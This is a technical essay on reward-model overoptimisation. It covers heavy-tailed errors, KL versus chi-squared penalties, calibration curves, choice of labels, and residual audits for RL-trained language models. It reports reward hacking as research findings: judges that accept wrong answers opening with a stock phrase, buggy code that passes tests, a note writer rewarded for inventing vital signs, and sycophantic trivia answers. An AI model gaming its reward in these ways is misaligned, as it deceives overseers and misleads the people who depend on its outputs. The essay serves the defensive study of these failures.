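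Cai and colleagues write the resulting bias as the covariance, among equally correct outputs, between the reward and the score function s. This covariance resembles the missing term derived earlier, but holds the true reward fixed instead of the proxy score. They cite work in which LLM judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A model can very easily learn to add such a phrase. They also cite a finding that over 38% of the answers one rule-based checker rejected were correct. Many such errors come from formatting, so a model can often avoid them harmlessly by writing answers in a format the checker accepts.

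This could partly explain why, in Cai and colleagues' own experiments, rewards from a rule-based checker beat rewards from an LLM judge for all four models, averaged over six maths tests. A small Qwen maths model rose from 20.3% to 31.6% with the checker and to 27.0% with the judge. A Llama model rose from 12.6% to 15.9% with the checker but fell to 8.7% with the judge. The experiment didn't isolate which of the judge's errors were responsible.

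They also tested errors that depended on format. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but it rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, using a hash to decide each verdict. Training on these rewards lowered the Qwen model's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while runs with their two corrections reached 31.2% and 31.9%. These results don't show that the format dependence caused the drop, because the corrections assume constant error rates and leave that dependence in place. The corrections also change how the rewards enter GRPO, which may account for much of the difference.

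Real test suites seem to fall between these cases. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of naturally occurring test-suite errors, found that training did not amplify false positives on average. Their share fell in one of the three families of runs and stayed flat in the other two, even when training was continued to twice the length. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that could be identified in advance. The average error rate can therefore look harmless even when some tasks keep rewarding faulty code.

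### How the tail of the error shapes the curve

Reward models with continuous scores can fail even when their frozen error has nothing to do with quality. Write the score as U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V, and suppose V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If p(u) is the density of scores, the calibration curve has a simple form:

f(u) = E[V | U = u] = −p′(u)/p(u)

This follows from writing p(u) as the average of φ(u − X) over the errors, where φ is the normal density of V. Differentiating φ(u − X) multiplies it by −(u − X), which is −V, so p′(u) = −E[V | U = u]·p(u). The height of the curve, E[V | U = u], is therefore the proportional rate at which higher scores become rarer. That rate keeps increasing with normal errors, is constant with exponential tails, and falls to zero with heavy tails.

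| Score u | Normal error | Exponential tails | Heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With normal error, which has standard deviation 1, the graph is a straight line that rises without limit. With exponential error, a Laplace distribution with scale 1, it levels off at 1. With heavy-tailed error, a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, it climbs to about 1 near a score of 3, then falls back towards 0, the base policy's average.

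A score of 20 needs an extraordinary answer, an extraordinary error or some of each. If errors are normally distributed, two moderately unusual events are much more likely than one extreme event, so the answer and the error probably both contribute to the score. If errors are heavy-tailed, one huge error is the most likely explanation, and the answer is probably ordinary.

In *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find the same three shapes when they plot the average true goal of everything scoring above a threshold. They call it weak Goodhart when further optimisation is useless and strong Goodhart when it is harmful. For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors that follow a power law, they estimate that at a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, choosing more strictly than about the top half is already risky. At 0.99, the limit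 is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures depend on the assumed distributions, but they show that a measure can correlate strongly with the goal overall and still be a poor guide to it among the top scores.

### What a KL penalty can and can't do

A KL penalty doesn't always solve this by keeping the policy away from extreme outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies can have arbitrarily high average scores with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

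The construction makes very high scores slightly more common. With the Student's t error above, if a policy produces errors over 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, the average error rises by about 15 and the divergence is about 0.15. If it instead produces errors over a million in 0.001% of outputs, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5.

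This result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a policy with a tiny divergence can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, the score can rise sharply while the true reward barely changes.

The theorems with good news do need independence. The exponential tilt by the raw score multiplies each output's probability by

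exp(β·U) = exp(β·V) · exp(β·X)

If V and X are independent, the two factors act separately, so V has the same distribution as it would under a tilt by V alone. The error only accounts for some of the divergence. For a standard normal V, the average true reward is β, which rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues state this limit for light-tailed errors in general, but it holds only if the tails are lighter than exponential. With the Laplace error, the average of exp(β·X) becomes infinite at β = 1, so the tilt no longer exists, and true reward never exceeds 1. They find the same difference between light and heavy tails when they model optimisation as keeping only outputs above a threshold. Independent errors with tails lighter than exponential let true reward grow without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter,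 average true reward returns to its starting value.

Independence is hard to replace with a weaker condition. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal true reward V and a judge whose error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet very high scores come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large errors, because only ordinary answers have errors. They give the limit of average true reward as 0. The correct limit is 1, because answers near the top of the noisy range can reach a high score with a smaller error, but either limit supports their point. Average true reward is capped because the judge is perfect on the best and worst answers, and it would grow without limit if the judge made errors of the same size on excellent answers too.

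El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the measure's error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tails are heaviest where the goal is lowest. Selecting for the measure then drives the goal towards minus infinity, so optimising against a judge can be disastrous even if its scores are right on average for every kind of answer.

Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two open models to see which case real reward models resemble. The first model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. On random strings of tokens, the second model's scores were roughly normal, but the result for the first was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, for a divergence of over 13, whereas best-of-1,000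 has a divergence of at most 5.9.

This suggests light-tailed errors, although they measured scores rather than errors. The models are also old now, and a better search might find higher scores. The theorem about heavy tails shows only that bad policies exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase the score and the divergence together. They worry more about setups that hold the divergence to a fixed target.

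### Calibrating a heavy-tailed score

Exact calibration removes the incentive to seek outputs with huge errors. In the heavy-tailed example, raising an output's score from 5 to 20 lowers its calibrated value from 0.83 to 0.20. The calibrated value never gets much above 1, so no policy can raise its average without limit.

In best-of-n, if the developer ranks answers by raw score, the winner's true reward averages about 0.87 with 16 answers but only 0.35 with 1,000. If the developer ranks the 1,000 answers by exact f instead, the winner's true reward averages about 1, because the winner comes from near the peak.

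Isotonic regression can't reproduce the fall. With unlimited labels, it would follow the true curve up to a score of about 2.4 and then stay flat at 0.93, the average true reward of everything above that point. That prediction holds if the developer breaks ties at random. If the code breaks ties by raw score, best-of-n with many answers again picks the answers with the largest errors, and true reward falls towards zero while the fitted curve still predicts 0.93.

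Curves with a fixed shape can do worse. The best straight line through this population is 0.25u, which predicts 2.5 for a score of 10, where the true value is 0.41. Most of the labels are near the middle, where the line fits fairly well, and the line extends that trend to extreme scores.

Few labelled outputs score high enough to reveal the fall. Of 1,000 labelled outputs from the base policy, about ten would score above 5 and one above 10. The true average above 5 is 0.63, well below the peak of 1, but an average of ten labels has a standard error of about 0.3, so a developer could easily mistake the fall for chance. The developer can therefore have a curve that fits almost all the data well and still know very little about the scores that strong optimisation will reach.

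Clipping the score at a maximum also bounds it and needs no labels. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping causes problems if the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Calibration, by contrast, lowers extreme scores only as far as the labels justify.

### When true reward rises and then falls

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised against the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the change in true reward with

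best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, with separate values for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

They inferred that independent normal noise can't explain this shape by itself, because with such noise, stronger selection keeps raising true reward, as in the best-of-16 example. Something else must cause the fall, possibly heavy-tailed error or error that depends on quality.

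Kwa and colleagues favour the second explanation because the reward models they examined looked light-tailed. An answer that exploits a reward model's mistakes may also have features that make it worse, such as padding or false confidence. They don't rule out that the older reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

For a fixed prompt, best-of-n selects responses by score alone. If it makes true reward fall on that prompt, the prompt's exact calibration curve must also fall somewhere, whether the cause is heavy tails or dependence. Reinforcement learning doesn't select by score alone, so the decline in true reward under reinforcement learning could happen even if the curve rises all the way.

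### Errors that help training, and errors that don't matter

All of this concerns which policies score well, not how training reaches them. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, according to how they affect the growth of true reward during policy-gradient training. Their results on rare and mediocre outputs, mentioned earlier, are part of this classification.

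| Error in the reward | When it applies | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: a bad output scores above the best one | The policy can reach the bad output | Training may lead to reward hacking |
| Harmful: a bad output gets a middling score | The initial policy writes it more often than the best output | Training can stall around it |
| Benign: the wrong score is below the policy's initial average | The output isn't one of the best, and doesn't share its features with high scorers | Little, because the output generally doesn't gain probability |
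| Benign: the score is wrong on a very rare output | The initial policy almost never writes it, and training lasts a fixed time | Almost none |
| Beneficial: a mediocre output scores too low | The initial policy writes it more often than the best output | Training can reach the best output sooner |

The row about rare outputs is compatible with the theorem on heavy tails, in which very rare outputs are enough to ruin the result. The theorem is about which policies exist, while the row describes where gradient training gets to in a limited time. The row's result also assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so no single error can be enormous. A direct search for high scores, or best-of-n with a very large n, can still find an error that training would almost never produce.

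Calibration may not improve every training run, because some reward errors are beneficial. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best output is worth 1, a more common mediocre output 0.8, and everything else −1. A policy trained on these true rewards first concentrates on the mediocre output and stays stuck there for a long time. If the mediocre output is wrongly scored at −1, the policy goes straight to the best one. Calibration with enough labels would correct that score to 0.8 and bring back the delay.

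A similar effect appeared when a language model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. If the model started out much better at the easier constraint, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only that one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy at the start, both reward schemes tended to work. A developer choosing between them therefore needs to know how often the model already succeeds before training, and comparing the reward with the true objective won't show this.

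## Check overlap and decide which outputs to label

Labels on the base policy's outputs help predict a new policy's true reward only if the base policy also produces the kinds of output the new policy produces. The ratio ρ(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) measures this overlap. If ρ never exceeds 3, anything that makes up 30% of the new policy's outputs makes up at least 10% of the base policy's, so an ordinary labelled sample contains many examples of it. If ρ reaches 1,000, the new policy may mostly produce outputs that appear about once in a thousand labelled outputs.

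### A bound on the gap

Under the base policy, ρ averages 1 and the residual averages zero, so the average residual under the new policy is

E_π[V − f(U)] = E₀[(ρ − 1)·(V − f(U))]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares:

|E_π[V] − E_π[f(U)]| ≤ √( χ²(π ‖ π₀) · Var₀(V − f(U)) )

Here χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E₀[(ρ − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy, which is the variance of ρ. In the earlier table of twenty answers, one training run doubled the probability of an answer worth 4 and stopped producing one worth 9, so χ² is 2/20 = 0.1. The residual variance is 2.1, so the gap can be at most 0.46. The actual gap was 0.25.

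*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the divergence of best-of-n when scores have no ties:

χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

For the best of 16, this is 225/31, or about 7.26. In the bell-curve example, the residual variance is 0.5, so the bound on the gap is 1.91. That is more than the winner's true reward of 1.25, even though the actual gap is zero.

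The bound is this loose because it counts every change in probability, including changes that depend only on the score, which can't open a gap. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz within each score leaves those out and gives a tighter bound:

|E_π[V] − E_π[f(U)]| ≤ √( E₀[Var₀(ρ | U)] · Var₀(V − f(U)) )

For a score-only optimiser, the first factor is zero. For a trained network, a developer can estimate it from the log-probabilities used in the earlier check, but it is often discouragingly large. Suppose ρ averages 1 at a given score and its logarithm is normally distributed. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of ρ is 1.7. If the standard deviation is 3, which isn't much for an answer of several hundred words, the variance is about 8,100.

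A small divergence isn't always safer than a large one, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worth 0, where the proxy wrongly scores the second as 1. The proxy's average under the base policy is 0.33 too high. Raising the first output's probability to 70% gives a χ² of 0.6 and reduces the overestimate to 0.15. Shifting seven percentage points of probability from the third output to the second gives a χ² of just 0.03 but increases the overestimate to 0.40.

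### Penalising chi-squared instead of KL

A developer can use a bound of this kind to choose a training penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy that has a positive correlation κ with the true reward on the base policy's outputs. The proxy doesn't have to be calibrated. Write ΔV and ΔU for the changes in average true reward and average proxy score between the base policy and the new one, and σ_V and σ_U for their standard deviations under the base policy. They prove that

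ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/κ) · ( ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − κ²)·χ²) )

If the bracket is positive, the true reward has risen. This suggests maximising E[U] − λ√χ², with λ = σ_U·√(1 − κ²). For a proxy with a correlation of κ = 0.9, λ is 0.44σ_U, and for one with κ = 0.5, it is 0.87σ_U.

In the best-of-16 example κ is 0.71, and the winner's score is 1.77 standard deviations above average. The penalty term is 0.71 × 2.69 = 1.91, so the theorem guarantees only that true reward falls by no more than about 0.20, although it actually rises by 1.25. κ would have to exceed 0.76 for the theorem to guarantee any improvement from the best of 16 normally distributed scores. Laidlaw and colleagues state clearly that their theorem guarantees an improvement in true reward if the bracket is positive, but not that the bracket can be made positive.

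The chi-squared divergence penalises a policy much more than KL does for raising the probability of outputs that the base policy rarely writes. If training makes an output 1,000 times as likely, it adds its new probability times about 6.9 (log 1,000) to KL, but its new probability times about 1,000 to χ². A policy therefore can't exploit heavy-tailed errors while keeping its χ² small. The policy that produced errors over a million in 0.001% of its outputs had a KL divergence of 0.0003, but its χ² is about 90 million.

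The language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the proxy without a penalty reduced true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With a KL penalty it reached 16.81, and with a chi-squared penalty 16.94. These are medians of five runs, each with the penalty strength that worked best. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation among the KL runs (0.27), so using either penalty mattered far more than which one. The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

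For agents that act over many steps, what the penalty compared mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared divergence. In a simulator of insulin dosing, a policy can choose almost the same dose as the base policy at each moment and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in these choices gave true rewards of −73,400 (KL) and −74,800 (chi-squared), no better than the base policy's −72,600. Penalising differences in the states and actions the agent reached gave −48,900 and −47,600. This distinction applies to agents that use tools over many turns, but not to a chatbot that writes one answer per prompt.

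These guarantees also assume that the labelled outputs come from the base policy. Many developers reuse preference data produced by other models, and a small divergence from the base policy then offers much less protection. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct a case with three possible answers in which the best one makes up more than half the data. A poor answer appears in a single comparison and wins by luck. Several standard methods then have about a 10% chance of learning a policy at least 0.15 worse than the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1, however large the dataset is. One of these methods uses a chi-squared penalty. They note that this result doesn't contradict that method's published guarantee, which assumes data from the base policy.

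### Low error without low regret

Regret is how far the optimised policy falls short of the best one available. Low training error does not guarantee low regret, as the title of a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues states (cited in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024). Dandapanthula and colleagues use a stylised model to show how large the difference between training error and regret can be.

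Suppose one in every 1,000 of the base policy's outputs is bad and the rest are good. Good outputs are worth 0, and the judge correctly scores them 0. Bad outputs are worth −1, but the judge scores them +1. This 2-point error affects one output in 1,000, so the judge's mean-squared error is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. The judge also misranks only about one in 500 random pairs of outputs.

Tilting by the judge's score with β = 10 multiplies the weight of each bad output by exp(10), about 22,000. The bad outputs then have a total weight of 22, compared with 0.999 for the good ones, so about 96% of the optimised policy's outputs are bad. True reward falls from −0.001 to −0.96. The chi-squared bound is very loose for best-of-n but exact here. With χ² at 914 and the variance of the judge's error at 0.004, the gap between judge and truth grows by 1.91, the most the bound allows.

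Labelling random base-policy outputs probably won't reveal the problem. There is about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that 500 of them include no bad output, in which case the judge's measured error is exactly zero. A 95% chance of finding at least one bad output requires about 3,000 labels. Reweighting the labelled outputs to resemble the optimised policy doesn't help, because at this divergence 500 labels have an effective sample size of about 0.5.

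Ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, has the same weakness, and it also ignores how far apart the rewards are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can therefore rank every output correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy produced different policies. In the experiments of *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), language models did better with moderately accurate reward models than with the most accurate ones. So a developer who picks the reward model with the lowest test error may not get the safest policy or the fastest training.

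### What to do with one bad label

Suppose the developer is lucky and one of the 500 labelled outputs is bad. To compare corrections, assume there are 100 distinct bad outputs, each with a base probability of 0.00001.

| Correction | Reward for bad outputs | Share of bad outputs after tilting with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 95.7% |
| Correct only the labelled output | −1 for that one, +1 for the other 99 | 95.6% |
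| Correct every output with the same score | −1 | About 1 in 22 million |
| Isotonic fit with many labels | −0.001, the same as good outputs | 0.1%, as in the base policy |

Correcting one bad output achieves almost nothing, because the optimiser moves to the other 99. Even after 70,000 random labels, half the bad outputs would be unlabelled, and tilting would still produce bad outputs about 92% of the time.

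Calibration normally means applying the same correction to every output with a given score. That solves the problem here because every output that scores 1 is bad. It is riskier when good outputs share the score. Suppose the base policy also writes excellent outputs, worth +1 and scored +1, with a total probability of 0.003. The true average at that score is then 0.5, but a single labelled output has a one-in-four chance of being bad. A developer who set the whole score to −1 after seeing one bad output would suppress three excellent outputs for every bad one. With enough labels to get the average right, tilting raises true reward from 0.002 to 0.19, as the curve predicts, provided that the optimiser changes the outputs' probabilities only according to their scores.

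The isotonic fit can't decrease as the score rises, so it pools both scores at the overall average of −0.001. The resulting curve is flat, so optimising against it doesn't change the policy. This prevents the harm, but the policy also doesn't learn to avoid the bad outputs it already writes.

But isotonic regression pools scores only as much as it has to. If we add a middle group that makes up 10% of the base policy's outputs, with scores and true rewards of 0.5, the fit pools the middle and top scores at 0.485 and leaves the bottom at 0. Tilting by this curve makes about 93% of outputs good and 0.9% bad, whereas tilting by the judge's own score makes 58% bad. The calibrated curve preserves most of the learning, although bad outputs become nine times as common as before.

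If no labelled output scored 1, the calibrated reward for outputs that do depends on how the code extrapolates above the highest labelled score. If the code carries the last fitted value forward, the optimiser gains nothing by pushing scores past that point. It still gets the full benefit of doing so if the code keeps the judge's own score or extends a rising line. Most software controls this with a single setting, which in this example matters more than the next few hundred labels.

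### Choosing labels by where optimisation could go

Dandapanthula and colleagues treat the choice of outputs to label as a design problem. Their protocol is:

1. Draw outputs from some distribution q, and have an expert label them.
2. Use the labels to correct the judge, which gives a new reward r.
3. Optimise the base policy against r.

They define regret with the KL penalty included, as the best achievable value of E[V] − (1/β)·D(π ‖ π₀) minus the value that the optimised policy achieves. If step 3 produces the exact exponential tilt, then

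regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_q(V − r)

The variance is the recalibration error, which measures how much the corrected reward disagrees with the truth on the kind of output that was labelled. It is a variance because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the tilt. C is the coverage factor, the largest value of π_t(y)/q(y) over all outputs y and all policies π_t obtained by tilting with a mixture (1 − t)·r + t·V.

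The proof moves gradually from r to V. Along that path,

regret = β · ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · Var_{π_t}(V − r) dt

Each variance under π_t is at most C times the variance under q, and the integral of 1 − t is 1/2.

In the example with rare bad outputs, let r be the uncorrected judge. Its regret is 1.6, of which 0.96 is lost true reward and 0.64 is needless divergence. If q is the base policy, C is 957, and the measured error of 0.004 only limits regret to about 19, which is too loose to be useful. If q instead drew good and bad outputs equally often, C would be 2, and a reward model with the same measured error would have a regret of at most 0.04.

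A developer can't compute C, because it depends on the unknown V. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider a set of rewards that might be right. For each output, they take the highest probability that tilting by any reward in the set would give it. Rescaling these maxima to add up to one gives the envelope distribution, which has the smallest worst-case C of any q. This is because, for any q, the largest ratio of the maxima to q is at least the q-weighted average of that ratio, which equals the sum of the maxima. When q is proportional to the maxima, the ratio is the same everywhere, so its largest value equals that sum.

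Their set contains every reward that differs from the judge by a correction with a standard deviation of at most M, measured on the judge-optimised policy, and a range of at most S. If p is the probability that the judge-optimised policy gives an output, the highest possible probability is

p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(−β·σ)), where σ = min{ M/√(p(1 − p)), S }

The correction that achieves this raises the reward of that one output by σ and leaves the rest unchanged. The formula uses no labels, only the policy optimised against the current judge. The envelope gives more weight than that policy does to outputs the policy rarely produces. This helps when the judge underrates good outputs, because optimising against the judge makes the policy unlikely to sample them.

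With M = 1 and S = 2 in the rare-output example, the envelope is almost uniform over the 100 bad outputs and the good one. Finding every bad output takes about 520 labels on average when sampling from the envelope, compared with about 520,000 when sampling from the base policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no other distribution can do substantially better if each label corrects only one output. If a correction covers the whole group, labelling one bad output is enough, so the method of repair can matter as much as the choice of q.

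One way to sample from the envelope is rejection sampling, which draws outputs from the judge-optimised policy and keeps each one with a probability that rises as p falls. This is simple but can be too slow to use. In one simulation with only five possible outputs, it would have needed 240,000 draws for each one kept. The other way is to train the policy with a bonus for outputs with low p, chosen so that the exact tilt is the envelope. On small test problems, one optimiser recovered the envelope every time, but a more ordinary one, Adam with sampled gradients, succeeded in only 81 of 486 runs at the strongest setting. Dandapanthula and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated a scalable version for language models.

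The theory assumes that the true reward and the corrected reward both lie in the chosen set around the current judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues say that a developer typically cannot verify this. A developer can make it true by choosing a wide enough set, but the guarantee may then become useless. In their medical experiment, all rewards ran from 0 to 1, M was 1 and S was at least 2, which allows for any error the judge could make. But the acceptance rate in rejection sampling equals exp(−βS) times the envelope's worst-case C. With β = 10 and their target acceptance rate of 80%, C is at least 390 million. This makes the bound too loose to be informative for the medical notes, so the evidence for the method there comes from the experimental results.

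### Testing the envelope

In that experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a larger model, the judge, scored each note for completeness. Because the judge gave credit for recording vital signs, it rewarded notes that made them up. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a pulse of 72 and other invented figures, and the judge gave it full marks.

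GPT-5.6 Terra labelled eight notes in place of the expert, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The writer then trained against the revised judge. The table gives averages over three repetitions.

| Notes labelled | Training updates | Quality, from 0 to 1 | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0 | 0.651 | 1.6% |
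| From the base policy | 64 | 0.589 | 15.1% |
| From the judge-optimised policy | 64 | 0.680 | 0.5% |
| From the envelope | 64 | 0.666 | 2.1% |
| From the base policy | 128 | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| From the envelope | 128 | 0.658 | 1.0% |

After 128 updates, the difference in quality between the envelope and the base policy was 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. The instructions revised with base-policy notes warned against unsupported claims but only capped or reduced the score for invented vital signs. The instructions revised with envelope notes gave invented vital signs the lowest score.

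Eight labels made a large difference, but the envelope may not be the reason. Labelling the judge-optimised policy's outputs did at least as well, and the resulting notes had about one fewer unsupported claim each. Of the 24 notes each method picked, 17 were the same. Chance in training also affected the results. When Dandapanthula and colleagues kept the labels and revised instructions from one repetition and repeated only the training, the envelope's advantage in quality was 0.011 in one run and 0.070 in the other. An earlier version of the experiment, run only once and with different models, showed the same pattern. Severe fabrication rose from 0.8% to 17.4% with base-policy labels and fell to 0.2% with envelope labels.

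Their other experiment tested the theory more exactly. A model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Each question had only two possible answers, so the exponential tilt could be computed exactly. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% of the time after tilting by the judge with β = 4.

After 256 labels, the error was still 33.5% when the labels came from the base policy, compared with 4.8% for the judge-optimised policy and 2.1% for the envelope. Collecting a label for all 116 answers took over 14,000 draws from the base policy, 1,055 from the judge-optimised policy and 450 from the envelope. With two known answers per question, a developer could skip the sampling and label all 116 directly. The experiment isolates the effect of q, but its task is easier than finding unknown faults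 in long texts.

Labels from the envelope were clearly more useful than labels from the judge-optimised policy in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs by very different amounts, scoring them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. With 64 labels, the envelope brought regret below 0.2, while regret stayed above 3.4 when the labels came from the judge-optimised policy or were split evenly between that policy and the base policy.

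A simpler remedy is to label a few outputs at a time, correcting the faults found and repeating the optimisation after each round. If each bad output has a base probability of 0.0025 and β is 2, the judge-optimised policy writes the one scored 8 about 99.7% of the time, so labelling more of its outputs almost always finds the same fault. Once the developer corrects that output and repeats the optimisation, the policy writes the one scored 5 about 96% of the time. After another correction, it writes the one scored 3 about half the time, and after a third, it writes the last one about 5% of the time. Several small rounds therefore find faults that one large round misses, but they require more training runs.

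### Dividing a label budget

Base-policy labels don't have to be a random sample. Since f(u) is an average at a fixed score, a developer can decide how many outputs to label at each score without biasing it, as long as the choice within each score is random. The cheap judge makes this easy. In the rare-output example, scoring 100,000 base-policy outputs would turn up about 100 that score 1, and labelling five of those would expose the fault that 500 random labels probably miss. (An isotonic fit to such a sample should weight each score by how common it is under the base policy.)

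This doesn't find bad outputs hidden among many good ones with the same score. A trial optimisation might, because a fault has to be common in the optimised policy's outputs to do serious damage. If a fault makes up a share p of those outputs, labelling about 3/p of them at random gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a share of 5%, that is 60 labels, however rare the fault was under the base policy. The sample can still miss a fault with a smaller share, but on a scale from 0 to 1 such a fault can't reduce the average by more than 0.05.

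Using both kinds of label also keeps C under control. If half the labels come from each policy, no output is more than twice as likely under either policy as it is in the combined labels. After a correction, however, the next optimised policy may be unlike both, so it makes sense to save labels for more rounds. With 500 labels, a reasonable plan is:

1. Score a large sample of base-policy outputs and label 200 of them, spread evenly over the scores. Fit f, and keep it flat above the highest labelled score.
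2. Run a trial optimisation against f, at the full strength planned for the real one. A gentler trial may never reach the outputs that matter.
3. Label 60 random outputs from the trial and compare their average with what f predicts. If the residual has a standard deviation of 0.3, this measures the gap to within about 0.08 either way.
4. If f is too high, find out what the overrated outputs have in common. Condition on that feature or rewrite the judge's instructions, so that the correction covers outputs nobody has labelled.
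5. Return to the base policy and repeat steps 2 to 4, for up to three rounds and 180 labels in all.
6. Keep the remaining 120 labels for the final policy's outputs, and don't use them to fit anything.

The 200/180/120 split is a starting point, and the right split depends on the optimiser. For best-of-n with a separate curve for each prompt, the mix of outputs at each score doesn't change, so nearly all the labels can go to base-policy outputs. Long training runs with a weak penalty need more rounds. If the developer suspects that the judge underrates good work, more labels should go to low-scoring base-policy outputs, because trial optimisation against that judge selects against them.

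## Audit the calibration and act on a failure

The last 120 labels in that plan are for an audit. The developer samples outputs from the optimised policy, gets trusted labels for some of them, and tests whether the residual V − f(U) still averages zero. The average residual is the average gap between true reward and the calibrated proxy for this policy. The audit works whatever the optimiser did and doesn't rely on mean sufficiency.

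### The residual test

Suppose m labelled outputs have residuals with average d and standard deviation σ. The standard error of d is σ/√m, and at the usual 5% level the calibration fails the test if d is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ, the developer needs δ to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

m = (2.80·σ/δ)²

The table assumes rewards from 0 to 1 and a residual standard deviation of 0.25, including any noise in the labels.

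| Labels | Standard error | Gap detected four times in five | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.050 | 0.14 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.07 | 29% |
| 400 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 80% |
| 1,600 | 0.006 | 0.018 | Over 99% |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy, which would detect gaps of about 0.10 to 0.05 here.

A pass on a small sample is weak evidence. If 100 residuals average −0.04, the calibration passes, but the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to +0.01, so the proxy could be overstating true reward by 0.09. Under a stricter rule, the developer chooses a tolerable gap in advance and passes the calibration only if the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a true gap of zero, the developer needs about 260 labels for an 80% chance of passing.

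The developer should freeze the policy and the curve before the audit, use the prompts and sampling settings planned for deployment, and choose at random which outputs to label. The developer must not have used the audit labels to fit f or to choose the policy. Repeated audits need a stricter threshold, because 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

One check that needs no new labels is whether many of the new policy's scores lie above the highest labelled score. If they do, f is extrapolating. Landesberg and Narayan by default refuse to report a policy's absolute value if more than 5% of its scores fall outside the labelled range and the curve is flat at the edge. Optimisation pushes scores upwards, so an optimised policy is especially likely to trigger this rule.

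When the audit fails, some of the error may come from the original fit. If f was fitted to 200 labels, its average has a standard error of about 0.018 even on base-policy outputs, so a residual of −0.05 isn't clear evidence that optimisation broke the calibration. The source of the error doesn't matter for deciding whether to trust this curve on this policy.

### The test on five policies

Landesberg and Narayan tried the audit on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 was the trusted judge, and GPT-4.1 nano, about 16 times cheaper, was the proxy. They fitted the curve to answers from Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on four other policies: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy built to give unhelpful, confusing answers.

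The first three policies passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the calibrated proxy greatly overstated its quality. All the policies answered the same prompts, so a change in prompts can't explain the failure. The unhelpful policy's answers were worse than base policy answers that got the same score from the cheap judge.

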